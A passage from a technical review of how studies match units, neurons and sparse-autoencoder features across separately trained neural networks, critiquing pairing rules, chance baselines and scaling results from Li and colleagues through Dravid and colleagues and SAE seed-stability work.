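Exclusive partners lower the mean by only 0.03 to 0.05. The layers differ far more, by about 0.33 between conv1 and conv4, and both rules put them in the same order. For the question of which layers are most alike, the choice of rule made no difference here, at least for this one pair of networks. (Li and colleagues describe conv1 and conv5 as the layers with the highest matches, but conv5 ranks fourth of the five under both rules.)

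A minority of channels lose correlation under one-to-one assignment. Li and colleagues observe that the two rules mostly agree on the channels with high correlations, and that where they disagree, the one-to-one partner is often much worse. Channels that keep their partner lose nothing, so the average loss per changed channel is the drop in the mean divided by the share of channels that change partner. This average is 0.15 in conv1, 0.12 in conv2 and between 0.06 and 0.09 in the deeper layers, but individual channels can lose much more.

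Li and colleagues also take the rules' agreement as a sign that "for many units a one-to-one assignment is possible". The agreement rate is weak evidence for this, because the rules often agree on noise too. The channels on which they agree must all have different best matches. If the entries were independent noise, best match would use only about 63% of Net2's channels, so the rules could agree on at most about 63% of channels on average. Only conv1, at 73%, is clearly above that limit. Many of the shared pairs in conv1 also have correlations close to 1, which is stronger evidence.

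### Six filters against five

Li and colleagues suggest that a channel can have a good best match but a bad one-to-one partner because the two networks use different numbers of units for the same job. Suppose Net1 has six filters that together cover a range of human faces, and Net2 covers the same range with five. A one-to-one rule can pair five of the six with close counterparts, but it has to pair the sixth with an almost unrelated filter. Best match allows units to share a partner, so it pairs the sixth with one of the five face filters.

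A separate analysis in the same paper supports the idea that group sizes differ. Li and colleagues linked channels whose correlation exceeded a threshold, within and between networks. They then used spectral clustering, which looks for groups with strong links inside and weak links to the rest. One group in conv2 contains four channels of Net1 and three of Net2 that all respond to green objects. But they did not check whether the channels that lose most under one-to-one pairing belong to such unequal groups, so the explanation remained a hypothesis.

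Hubs are another possible explanation, because they would produce the same pattern of a few large losses even if the channels that share a hub had no learned feature in common.

### Which match, and compared with what

The paper doesn't make clear which rule its shares of unmatched channels are based on. They directly follow a remark that some neurons have no "one-to-one match", which suggests the optimal assignment. But "no match in Net2 with a correlation above 0.5" literally describes best match, and the plots the paper cites for these figures show both rules. The difference could be large. In conv1, 27% of channels change partner between the rules, so if 17% are unmatched under best match, anywhere from 17% to 44% could be unmatched under one-to-one assignment.

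Li and colleagues give no chance baseline for any of these results. Sampling noise cannot explain correlations of this size. The validation set has 50,000 images, so even if each image counted as one observation, the best match among 384 unrelated channels would have a correlation of only about 0.013. But shared factors such as brightness could contribute. Comparing a pair of untrained networks would have shown how much of the 0.37 in conv4 comes from such factors.

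Without that comparison, the fall from conv1 to conv4 could mean that the networks learn less in common in the deeper layers or that the chance level is lower there. The gap between the two rules is just as hard to interpret, since a shared factor can raise the best-match mean much more than the one-to-one mean.

Correlation captures only linear relations, so Li and colleagues also paired channels by mutual information, which measures how much knowing one channel's activation reduces uncertainty about the other's. They estimated mutual information from histograms of 60,000 sampled activations. Of the eight most similar pairs in conv1, seven were the same under both measures. Their notebook shows that this comparison used best match and covered only the eight best and eight worst matches in conv1 and conv2. This result supports correlation as a measure for the clearest pairs, but it does not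 show whether the one-to-one pairs would also stay the same.

Li and colleagues name the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm, which John Hopcroft, one of the paper's authors, developed with Richard Karp in the 1970s. That algorithm only maximises the number of pairs. Since every channel of Net1 has a correlation with every channel of Net2, any complete pairing would satisfy it, including a random one. The published means rule out a random pairing, because one chosen without regard to similarity would hardly come within 9% of the best-match mean in every layer.

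The code also points to a weighted method. Li and colleagues list NetworkX, a Python package for working with graphs, among the software their code needs. According to the package's documentation page *Matching*, its maximum-weight function uses two methods by Jack Edmonds that do solve the weighted problem. The running times in the notebook fit too, growing almost exactly as the cube of the number of channels, from 11 seconds for 96 channels to about 700 for 384. The mention of Hopcroft–Karp is therefore most likely a slip that did not affect the results.

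### Predicting one unit from a few

A channel without a close partner may still correspond to a combination of several channels. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a linear map that predicts each channel $b_j$ of Net2 from a weighted sum of Net1's channels $a_i$. The map minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty on the size of the weights:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j \Big(b_j - \sum_i W_{ji}\,a_i\Big)^2\Big] + \lambda \sum_{i,j} |W_{ji}|.$$

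The penalty pushes most weights to zero, and a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer channels in each prediction. Before training, Li and colleagues scaled all channels to the same variance, so that channels with large activations would not dominate the error.

A moderate penalty left an average of 4.7 Net1 channels in each conv1 prediction and 2.5 in each conv2 prediction. Even these counts may include channels that hardly matter. In one conv1 example, the notebook lists three channels with weights of 0.35, 0.27 and 0.008.

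Li and colleagues took one-to-one matches as evidence of a "local" code, in which a single unit matters enough that different networks each learn it. They took units that several others predict well as evidence of a "slightly distributed" code. If accurate prediction had needed nearly all the weights, they would have called the code fully distributed. They concluded that the first two layers mix local and slightly distributed codes.

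Unlike one-to-one pairing, the sparse map lets several channels of Net1 combine to predict one channel of Net2, and lets one channel of Net1 contribute to any number of predictions. If the penalty left only one weight per prediction, the result would be a best match from Net2 to Net1, apart from the sign of the correlation. If the sparse map predicts better than one-to-one pairing, the improvement could therefore come from combining channels or simply from reusing them.

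The published numbers allow a rough comparison with one-to-one pairing. If a channel and its partner have correlation $r$, the partner leaves a share $1 - r^2$ of the channel's variance unexplained. On the paper's scale, a map that predicts nothing has an error of about 0.5, judging by the errors of 0.48 to 0.52 across layers under the strongest penalty. If the optimal assignment has mean correlation $\bar r$, predicting each channel from its assigned partner therefore gives an error of at most about $0.5\,(1 - \bar r^2)$.

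| Layer | One assigned partner (at most) | Sparse map | Map without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 0.28 | 0.235 | 0.170 |
| conv2 | 0.37 | 0.392 | 0.372 |
| conv3 | 0.40 | – | 0.434 |
| conv4 | 0.44 | – | 0.478 |
| conv5 | 0.43 | – | 0.484 |

In conv1, the extra channels seem to help, but the sparse map does only modestly better than a single exclusive partner. In conv2, the sparse map does no better than the single partner, perhaps because the penalty also shrinks the weights it keeps. The figure of 2.5 channels is therefore weaker evidence for a slightly distributed code in conv2 than it appears.

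In the deeper layers, conv3 to conv5, the map trained without a penalty has a higher error than the one-to-one pairing. A fully trained map should not, because it could copy that pairing exactly. Li and colleagues said they did not fully understand the poor results in these layers, and named a suboptimal map as one possible cause. Given these errors, that is the most likely explanation, so the results do not show whether a few units would be enough to predict one unit there.

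### Matching groups instead of units

Three years later, Hopcroft also co-wrote *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2018), which compared groups of units by the subspaces they span instead of pairing single units. Each unit's activations on $d$ inputs form a vector with $d$ entries, and the span of a group is the set of all weighted sums of its vectors. The next layer of a network receives only weighted sums of units' activations, so two groups with the same span can give it the same information.

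Let $X$ be a group of units in one network and $Y$ a group in the other. They form an **exact match** if

$$\operatorname{span}(z_X) = \operatorname{span}(z_Y).$$

Real activations never fit perfectly, so Wang and colleagues also define an approximate match with a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The distance from each unit's vector to the other group's span must be at most $\varepsilon$ times the vector's length.

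Combining two matches always gives another match, so one largest match, called the **maximum match**, contains all the others. A **simple match** is one that cannot be built by combining smaller matches. If two networks had learned the same individual units, most of their simple matches would contain one unit from each network.

An example in the paper's supplement has two inputs and two units in each network. The first network's units have the vectors $x_1 = (1,0)$ and $x_2 = (0,1)$, and the second network's have $y_1 = (1,0)$ and $y_2 = (1,1)$. The units $x_1$ and $y_1$ match exactly. The units $x_2$ and $y_2$ do not match because they point in different directions, although best match by cosine would pair them with a similarity of 0.71. But each network's two units together span the whole plane, so the two full groups match. The simple matches are $x_1$ with $y_1$, and both units with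 both units.

Groups can also have unequal sizes, so the six face filters could be matched as a group to the five. An exact match requires both groups to have the same span, and a group's span has as many dimensions as the group has units unless one unit is a weighted sum of the others. Six filters can therefore match five exactly only if at least one of the six is a weighted sum of the others. A sixth filter that detects something new about faces would prevent an exact match.

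To find the maximum match, the algorithm starts with all units of both layers. It removes every unit that the remaining units on the other side cannot reproduce within the tolerance, and repeats this until no more units drop out. Each removal shrinks a span, which can cause further removals on the other side. The reported similarity is the share of all units that remain:

$$s(\varepsilon) = \frac{|X^*| + |Y^*|}{|\mathcal X| + |\mathcal Y|},$$

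where $X^*$ and $Y^*$ are the two sides of the maximum match, and $\mathcal X$ and $\mathcal Y$ are the full layers.

For each experiment, Wang and colleagues trained five networks from different random starts and averaged the results over all pairs. They used VGG and ResNet image classifiers on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a smaller set of labelled pictures. The share was very low in most convolutional layers and almost zero in deep networks. It was higher near the input, where all networks receive the same images, and often near the output, where accurate networks have to give similar answers. Even there, few simple matches were small, and in one layer near the output they contained roughly 85 to 110 units. Wang and colleagues concluded that almost no single unit or small group had learned a similar representation in both networks.

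This seems far more pessimistic than the 2015 study, in which most conv1 channels had a match above 0.5. Much of the difference may come from the strictness of the test. A single unit lies within $\varepsilon$ of another unit's span only if the absolute value of the cosine between them is at least $\sqrt{1 - \varepsilon^2}$. Wang and colleagues used a tolerance of 0.3 for simple matches near the input, which requires a cosine of 0.95. A cosine of 0.5 would pass only at a tolerance of at least 0.87.

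Subspace matching can also miss directions that two networks do share. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be three perpendicular vectors of equal length. Suppose one network has the units $a+b$ and $a-b$, and the other has $a+c$ and $a-c$. Both networks represent $a$, and best match gives every unit a partner with a cosine of 0.5. Yet no unit lies near the other network's span, so the maximum match is empty at any tolerance below 0.71. A reviewer quoted on NIPS's page for *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) raised the same problem for representations spread across all units of a layer. (Later work on sparse autoencoders found that shared subspaces can in turn hide features that have no counterpart.)

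Johnson (2019), in *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations*, objected that hidden layers can have no subspace match even if they are isomorphic as vector spaces and the networks give the same outputs. But any two subspaces of equal dimension are isomorphic, so this is a very weak similarity. His example also fails with the weights he prints, because the first hidden unit has the same activations in both networks, which is an exact match, and the outputs differ. The example with $a$, $b$ and $c$ makes a better case against the measure, because the two networks do share a direction.

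The same NIPS reviewer asked for a "null hypothesis" test, such as comparing a trained network with an untrained one, and asked how large a maximum match must be to count as similarity. Wang and colleagues do not set such a level, but their supplement includes two comparisons with untrained networks. A trained and an untrained network matched very little, but two untrained networks matched "to some extent". Wang and colleagues attribute this to both networks drawing their weights from the same distribution. Trained networks with near-zero similarity can therefore be less similar than untrained ones, so untrained networks do not give a minimum for this measure. The comparison suggests that training made the spans of the two layers less alike, but it does not show whether the networks learned different things or spread the same information differently across their units.

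## Neurons paired only when each chooses the other: Rosetta neurons, 2023 to 2026

Wang and colleagues' near-zero scores from 2018 describe whole layers, so a minority of units could still recur from network to network. From 2023, several teams looked for such units. *Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2023) compared eight vision models, five that analyse images and three that generate them. Some had learned from class labels, some from captions and others from images alone. The team named the recurring units after the Rosetta Stone, which carries the same text in three languages.

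To compare a generator with an analysing model, the team generated 1,600 images and passed them through the analysing model. They correlated every unit in one model with every unit in the other across all images and image positions, and kept a pair only if each unit was among the other's five most similar units. A unit can therefore belong to up to five pairs, so this rule is looser than mutual nearest neighbours.

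To find units common to several models, the researchers kept the generator's units that had a partner in every analysing model. Several of these units often responded to the same thing, such as edges or faces, so the researchers also matched the generator with itself and merged the units that paired up. This typically left about 50 concepts.

### What "best buddies" are evidence of

The filter came from *Best-Buddies Similarity for Robust Template Matching* (Dekel, Oron and colleagues, 2015), which presents a method for finding a patch of one image in another. The method turns the patch and each candidate match into sets of points, with colour and position as coordinates, and scores the candidate by the share of points in mutual nearest-neighbour pairs, or "best buddies". Points on a changed background mostly stay unpaired, so they have little effect on the score. On 105 pairs of video frames,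 the method located objects better than seven alternatives. Dekel and colleagues also calculated that, for one-dimensional samples from two normal distributions, the expected score is highest when the distributions are the same. *Rosetta Neurons* cites this result as the reason mutual pairing "discards noisy matches".

The result supports less than that. In an extended version of the work, Oron, Dekel and colleagues (2016), in *Best-Buddies Similarity*, derived the limit for large independent samples on a line. If the two sets have densities $f$ and $g$, the expected share of paired points tends to

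$$\int \frac{f(x)\,g(x)}{f(x)+g(x)}\,dx = \frac12 - \frac14\,\chi^2(f,g),$$

where $\chi^2$ is a distance between the two distributions that is zero when they are the same. Two samples from one distribution therefore pair half of their points, the highest possible limit, although no point in one sample has a particular counterpart in the other. The formula $nm/(n+m-1)$ gives the same half for a square matrix of independent similarities.

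A high share of mutual pairs is thus evidence that two sets are alike as populations, but much weaker evidence that the units in any single pair correspond. Dekel and colleagues caution that best buddies are not necessarily true corresponding points. Two networks whose units were drawn at random from the same population could reach the maximum without sharing any units.

The filter is even weaker when five neighbours are allowed. In a square matrix of independent noise, a unit is among the five units most similar to its own best match with probability $1 - 1/2^5$, or 97%, so nearly every unit keeps at least one partner. *Rosetta Neurons* gives no chance level for how many units would survive in unrelated vision models.

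Two other results are evidence that the pairs are real. In heat maps, the paired units respond to the same parts of an image. The team also used the pairs to help a generator reproduce 5,000 photographs by matching its activations to those of the analysing models. This raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of pixel accuracy, from 13.99 to 15.42 decibels. Some pairs may still reflect context more than content. One "tongue" pair responded where a dog's tongue would normally be, although no tongue was visible in the image.

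### GPT-2 neurons scored by best match

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for recurring neurons in language models and used best match instead. They took five GPT-2 models of the same size that started from different random weights, and correlated their neurons over 100 million tokens. The score of neuron $i$ in the first model is its excess correlation,

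$$\varrho_i = \frac14 \sum_{m} \Big( \max_j \rho_{ij}^{(m)} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{(m)} \Big),$$

where $m$ runs over the other four models and $\rho_{ij}^{(m)}$ is the correlation with neuron $j$ of model $m$. In the baseline term, $\bar\rho_{ij}^{(m)}$, random mixtures of the neurons in each layer replace the neurons themselves.

The baseline, like the data, uses the largest of many correlations. But a mixture of neurons still carries information that the two models share, so subtracting the baseline tests whether single neurons are better counterparts than arbitrary combinations, not how well unrelated networks would match.

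Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, a threshold they say has no principled basis. In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed. The share was 4.16% in GPT2-small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) applied the same maximum, baseline and threshold to successive training checkpoints of five GPT-2 Small models, but scored each pair of models separately instead of averaging over four.

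### Mutual pairs in models of up to 30 billion parameters

In 2026, Dravid and colleagues again used mutual pairing, but with one nearest neighbour instead of five, to study how the number of shared neurons changes as models grow. They compared neurons from all layers at once, so a neuron in an early layer of one model could pair with one in a late layer of another.

For language, they used models from four families, Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5, with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters and 40,000 to 2 million neurons. Because these families split text into tokens differently, they cut each text only where both models had a token boundary and averaged each neuron's activations within each piece.

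For vision, the team matched models that analyse images, from the OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio families, to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. The analysing models had up to 5 billion parameters, and each comparison used 50,000 generated images. The 2023 method had failed on diffusion models that build an image over many steps, and the new study used ones that generate it in a single step. Because generated images might have distorted the counts, the team also matched OpenCLIP to DINOv2 on both real and generated images. The generated images gave about 93% as many pairs as the real ones, and the two sets of pairs overlapped by roughly 0.8.

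Within each combination of families, they matched models of similar size and fitted a power law,

$$|\mathcal R| = c\,x^{\alpha},$$

where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of mutual pairs and $x$ is the average number of neurons in the two models. The exponent $\alpha$ was between about 0.5 and 0.7 for both language and vision. Larger models thus have more mutual pairs, but the share of neurons in a pair shrinks as $x^{\alpha-1}$. Each doubling of the number of neurons lowers that share by about 19% to 29%.

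The fits are close, with $R^2$ around 0.99, but several curves have only three points, and the longest, for Pythia and OPT, has six. The similar exponents across families are better evidence of a real pattern than the closeness of any single fit. The trend also held when Dravid and colleagues counted only neurons with partners in two other families.

DINOv3, a family of vision models, is an exception because its number of pairs does not rise steadily with model size. Dravid and colleagues suspect that the cause is its training method, which pushes intermediate activations to keep statistics from earlier in training. The exception suggests that applying the pairing rule to larger networks does not automatically produce the power law.

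### The same model trained twice

Models from different families differ in more than size. To isolate the effect of size, Dravid and colleagues used Pythia models of five sizes and, at each size, matched two that differed only in their random seed. All were trained with the same recipe on the same number of tokens. The table gives the number of mutual pairs at the end of training and before it began. Its last column is half the number of neurons in one model, which is the number of pairs expected if the similarities were independent.

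| Parameters | Neurons per model | Mutual pairs, trained | Share of neurons | Mutual pairs, untrained | Half the neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3,072 | 517 | 16.8% | 51 | 1,536 |
| 31M | 6,144 | 778 | 12.7% | 101 | 3,072 |
| 70M | 12,288 | 1,535 | 12.5% | 143 | 6,144 |
| 160M | 36,864 | 3,156 | 8.6% | 97 | 18,432 |
| 410M | 98,304 | 5,178 | 5.3% | 106 | 49,152 |

The largest of these models has 32 times as many neurons as the smallest but only ten times as many mutual pairs. The fitted exponent is 0.68, within the range for different families, so differences in training data or length cannot be the only reason the share of neurons in mutual pairs shrinks as models grow.

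The choice of comparison model made little difference. When Dravid and colleagues matched Pythia-160M with a GPT-2 model of similar size, 2,672 of Pythia-160M's 36,864 neurons (7.2%) had a mutual partner, compared with 8.6% when they matched it with a second Pythia seed. Most neurons therefore have no mutual partner even when the two models differ only in random seed.

### Far below one chance level and far above two others

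Dravid and colleagues measured two chance levels. For the first, they applied the rule to untrained networks, and the table shows the results for Pythia. The second is the shuffled-input count mentioned earlier, roughly 20 to 100 mutual pairs between trained models, which did not grow steadily with model size.

If the similarities between neurons were independent random numbers, about half of the neurons would be paired. Trained Pythia-410M networks have about a tenth as many pairs as that, but 49 times as many as untrained networks. A researcher who used random numbers as the baseline would therefore conclude that training makes networks less alike than chance, while one who used untrained networks would conclude that training makes them more alike.

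Hubs probably explain this gap, though the study does not test for them. Neurons that share a hub as their best match cannot all be the hub's own best match, as Schnitzer, Flexer and colleagues note in *Local and Global Scaling Reduce Hubs in Space* (2012).

The number of mutual pairs shows how concentrated the best matches are. A path can start at any neuron and repeatedly move to the current neuron's best match in the other network. Without ties, the similarity rises at every step until the path reaches two neurons that are each other's best match. Every neuron therefore leads to exactly one mutual pair, and the number of pairs equals the number of separate groups that the best matches form.

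If similarities were independent, groups would average four neurons, counting both networks. The untrained 410M models have 106 pairs between them, so their groups average about 1,850 neurons. The trained ones have 5,178 pairs, for an average of 38. Hubs are the more likely explanation for these large groups, because the neurons of one network are strongly related, so an accidental correlation with one of them tends to extend to many others. Long chains could also produce large groups without any hub. Counting how often each neuron is a best match would show whether hubs are responsible.

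Independent random numbers are therefore the wrong baseline for these networks. The measured nulls are better, but they do not give the number of accidental pairs among the 5,178 from trained networks, because training changes the relations between neurons and so may change the hubs. If training weakens the hubs, trained networks would have more accidental pairs than untrained ones.

After 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, the two 410M models had 9,770 mutual pairs, nearly twice as many as at the end of training. The count fell to 3,787 at 10,000 steps and was back above 5,000 by 25,000. The 160M models followed a similar course. At 1,000 steps the fitted exponent was 1.11, so the matched share was growing with model size. Dravid and colleagues conclude that the power law emerges only after sufficient training. The early peak could mean that the networks shared more neurons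 at that stage or that their best matches were less concentrated, and the counts alone are not enough to tell which.

Other evidence suggests that the trained pairs are not mostly accidents. When Dravid and colleagues set the activations of the 2,672 matched neurons in Pythia-160M to zero, the model's predictions worsened much more than when they zeroed the same number of unmatched neurons from the same layers. In a larger Pythia model, one matched neuron picked out JavaScript functions from a collection in six programming languages with an F1 score of 0.98 out of 1, while an unmatched neuron chosen by the same procedure scored 0.09. This is only one example, but an accidental pair would be unlikely to contain such a selective neuron.

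### A strict rule without a threshold

At the same similarity threshold, mutual pairing can never find more matches than best match. It found more in the published results for Pythia-160M because the two studies used different tests. Gurnee and colleagues required an excess correlation of 0.5 and found 1.26% by best match. In 2026, Dravid and colleagues required only that each neuron rank first for the other and found 8.6% by mutual pairing, almost seven times as many.

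The 8.6% therefore includes pairs of any strength. Applying a similarity threshold would show how much of the chance level matters. After shuffling, the correlation between two neurons over 10 million positions has a standard deviation of 0.0003. The highest correlation among 100,000 candidates would typically be little more than 0.001, unless rare bursts of activity coincided. A threshold of 0.1 would probably remove nearly all the shuffled pairs. It might remove fewer pairs between untrained networks, which can have real correlations because they read the same text.

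Dravid and colleagues did vary the rule in another way, by pairing two neurons when each was among the other's $k$ most similar. For both Pythia with OPT and the diffusion models with OpenCLIP, a larger $k$ gave more pairs, but the exponent stayed within a narrow range below 1, so the shrinking share is not specific to $k = 1$. This doesn't settle the threshold question, because a larger $k$ also lets in more weak pairs.

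### Fewer shared neurons or more copies

A mutual rule also leaves out duplicates. If three neurons in each network respond to the same thing, up to three pairs are possible, but the rule may produce only one. The matched share could shrink in larger networks because they have more copies of each shared neuron, even if the share of neurons with a counterpart stayed the same.

Duplication lowers the count by an amount that depends on how the copies differ. Suppose that each network has $d$ copies of a neuron and that the similarities between copies vary independently. The expected number of mutual pairs is then $d^2/(2d-1)$, so the share of copies with a partner falls from 100% for $d = 1$ to 60% for $d = 3$, and it stays above half for any $d$. Duplication of this kind therefore lowers the share by less than a factor of 2, which cannot explain the Pythia result, where the share fell by a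 factor of 3.2.

Suppose instead that some copies are cleaner than others. The cleanest copy in one network is the best match of every copy in the other, so only the two cleanest form a pair and the share paired is $1/d$. If every shared neuron had one copy in the smallest Pythia model and about three in the largest, duplication could explain the whole fall.

Dravid and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on competition for space. They assume that a network represents more features than it has neurons, where a feature here means a property of the input, not a unit of a sparse autoencoder. Some features get a neuron largely to themselves, while the rest are spread over neurons that mix many features. Each feature has an isolation score $s_r$, which compares the feature's contribution to its cleanest neuron with everything else that neuron carries. The importance of the $r$-th feature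 falls as $w_r \propto r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta > 1$, and the network divides a limited amount of isolation among the features:

$$\max_{s_r \ge 0} \sum_r w_r \log(1+s_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N.$$

Here $N$ is the number of neurons and $\kappa$ is a constant. The logarithm means that making a mixed feature cleaner helps more than purifying one that is already clean. At the optimum, the marginal benefit $w_r/(1+s_r)$ is the same for every feature with some isolation, which gives

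$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1 \quad \text{for } r < r_0,$$

and zero for less important features. Putting this into the budget shows that the cutoff $r_0$ grows as $N^{1/\beta}$. The features above any fixed isolation level are a constant fraction of $r_0$, so their number also grows as $N^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1.5$, a network with eight times as many neurons has four times as many well-isolated features, and their share of the neurons halves. Much of the added capacity goes into making features cleaner that were already isolated.

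In this account, isolated features recur because the same features are important in two networks trained on similar data. Mixed neurons do not recur, because each network mixes features differently. The observed exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 would require $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2. But Dravid and colleagues do not measure $\beta$ independently, and a suitable $\beta$ would fit any exponent between 0 and 1, so the exponent alone is a weak test of the model.

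The model also has a threshold that the measured counts lack. It counts a feature as shared only if its isolation score is above some value greater than 1 in both networks. If the scores are $s$ and $s'$, the correlation between the two neurons is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+1/s)(1+1/s')}},$$

which is above 0.5 whenever both scores are above 1. The 1.26% that Gurnee and colleagues found for Pythia-160M suggests that many of its mutual pairs fall short of that level, although their test was stricter still, because they also subtracted a baseline.

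The model also does not rule out duplicates. An isolation score above 1 prevents two features from sharing a dedicated neuron, but one feature can still have two such neurons. The model counts each feature once. Dravid and colleagues checked the model with simulations that give each isolated feature a single neuron in each network, so they did not test the effect of duplication. The correlation formula produces the second kind of duplication above. It is a product of one factor per network, so if a feature had several copies with different isolation scores, only the cleanest copy in each network would form a mutual pair.

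A better test of the model is its prediction that matched neurons become more selective in larger networks, while the rest remain mixed. For language models, Dravid and colleagues measured whether a neuron's output affects a few words strongly or many words slightly. Matched neurons became more selective in larger models, while the selectivity of unmatched neurons stayed near zero. For OpenCLIP, they asked GPT-5.4 whether the images that most activated a neuron had a single visual feature in common. As model size increased, the proportion with such a feature rose among matched neurons and fell among unmatched ones.

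These results are also evidence against growing duplication, since extra copies of clean neurons would make the unmatched group more selective. But the effect might be hard to see in an average, because copies would have to make up only about 12% of the unmatched neurons in Pythia-410M to explain the whole fall from 16.8% to 5.3%.

The check with larger $k$ supports the same conclusion. If $k$ is at least as large as the number of copies, the rule can pair every copy in one network with every copy in the other. If duplication grew with model size, this would add more pairs in large models than in small ones and raise the exponent. Dravid and colleagues saw no such rise, though a larger $k$ also admits weak pairs, which could hide it.

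The GPT-2 results are harder to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues found many near-duplicates among universal neurons, including 105 that respond to the marker at the beginning of a text, but few neurons with nearly identical weights. GPT2-small had more redundant weights than the larger GPT-2 model, the opposite of what we would expect if duplication grew with model size. It also had a higher share of universal neurons, at 4.16% against about 1.3%. Duplicates cannot have caused this difference, because best match counts every copy. Gurnee and colleagues left open whether size was the cause, and Pythia-160M had a share of only 1.26% despite having as many neurons as GPT2-small.

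Growing duplication is unlikely to explain most of the shrinking share, but it may explain part of it. To test this directly, researchers could apply the self-matching step from *Rosetta Neurons* to the Pythia models, merge the copies, and count the groups that have a counterpart in the other seed.

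## Sparse-autoencoder features compared across random seeds

The GPT-2 and Pythia neuron studies used different tests as well as different pairing rules, so the effect of the pairing rule can't be isolated by comparing their match rates. Studies of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) allow a closer comparison because two teams applied both best match and optimal assignment to the same features. Each team trained several SAEs on the same activations of one language model and changed only the random seed that sets the initial weights, so the features can be compared directly by cosine similarity.

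### Pairing every feature twice

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the output of the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They ran the Hungarian algorithm once on the cosines between the two SAEs' encoder directions (the rows of the encoder's weight matrix) and once on the cosines between their decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosines were at least 0.7.

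By this test, 42% of the features were shared. The distribution of cosines had two peaks, so most features had either a close counterpart or none. The average cosine was 0.72 where the two pairings agreed on the partner and 0.33 where they disagreed. In a much larger SAE, with 131,000 features on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M and compared all 36 pairs. About 35% of an SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature independently had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each new SAE, only about 1% would have been missing from all eight. Features must therefore differ widely in how often they reappear.

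Features without a counterpart can still be easy to describe. Paulo and Belrose had a language model write a description of each feature, then scored the description by how well it predicted where the feature was active. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87 out of 1, although the feature's average cosine similarity with its assigned partner was only 0.10.

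Paulo and Belrose also replaced the Hungarian algorithm with best match, the rule used in earlier studies of SAE stability. The shared fraction barely changed, and the vast majority of features had the same cosine under both rules. The mean cosine was slightly higher under best match at every width, sparsity and training length they tried. The features whose cosine rose were matched to a partner that the Hungarian algorithm had assigned to another feature. Paulo and Belrose consider one-to-one pairing more principled but found little practical difference.

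### A reappearance score for each feature

Gerasimov and colleagues made the opposite choice. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on layer 7 of GPT-2. These were TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ largest coefficients for each token, here 64, and set the rest to zero. For each feature $i$ of one SAE, with decoder direction $e_i$, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a cosine of at least 0.7:

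$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95} \sum_{s=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(e_i, e_j^{(s)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\}.$$

The mean of $\hat p_i$ over all features was about 0.75, which is also the average best-match rate over the 95 comparisons. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Gerasimov and colleagues call these groups stable and unstable.

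They chose best match because it takes less computation and gives a score for each feature. Whether a feature reappears then depends only on that feature and the other SAE. With optimal assignment, it would also depend on the other features in its own SAE, since one of them may be assigned its closest match. A low $\hat p_i$ under best match therefore means that most of the other SAEs contain no feature within the threshold.

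As a check, Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the matching with the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs features one-to-one. Of all the matches found by either rule, 97.8% were found by both, so the one-to-one rule found at least 97.8% as many matches as best match. If the same overlap holds across all comparisons, requiring one-to-one pairs would lower the average match rate from 75% to no less than 73%.

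The unstable features contributed disproportionately little to the SAE's reconstruction. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and often responded to fragments of words or to punctuation. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one to allow for the difference in frequency. Removing the unstable features still harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing the stable ones. A match rate counts every feature equally, so it understates how much of the reconstruction comes from features that reappear.

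The unstable features also lay in similar regions of the space from one SAE to the next. They filled fewer dimensions, with an effective rank of 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable features. The main directions of one SAE's unstable features described the unstable features of other SAEs well. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features in one SAE performed about as well on another, with an F1 score of about 0.7, compared with about 0.2 for labelling every feature unstable.

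Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the SAEs find the same subspace but divide it into different directions. They tested this on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but the features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. This shows that a shared subspace can produce unstable features, but not that it produces all the unstable features in GPT-2. Two SAEs can also find the same plane but share few features within it, so comparing subspaces cannot replace comparing units.

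### When two features can share a partner

The two rules can disagree only if features in one SAE compete for a partner in the other. Suppose two features $a_1$ and $a_2$ both have a cosine of at least $t$ with the same feature $b$, where $t$ is positive. Each lies within an angle of $\arccos t$ of $b$, so the angle between them is at most $2\arccos t$. Their cosine with each other must therefore satisfy

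$$\cos(a_1, a_2) \ge \cos(2\arccos t) = 2t^2 - 1.$$

At a cosine threshold of 0.9, two features from one seed can match the same feature from another seed only if their cosine with each other is at least 0.62. This minimum falls to 0.28 at a threshold of 0.8 and to −0.02 at 0.7. At 0.7, two orthogonal features can therefore both match a feature halfway between them, since each has a cosine of 0.707 with it. Best match would count both matches, while one-to-one assignment would count only one.

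Larger groups have to be more alike. If $m$ features share the partner $b$, their sum has a component of at least $mt$ along $b$, so the squared length of the sum is at least $m^2t^2$. Writing that squared length in terms of the average cosine $\bar c$ between different features of the group gives

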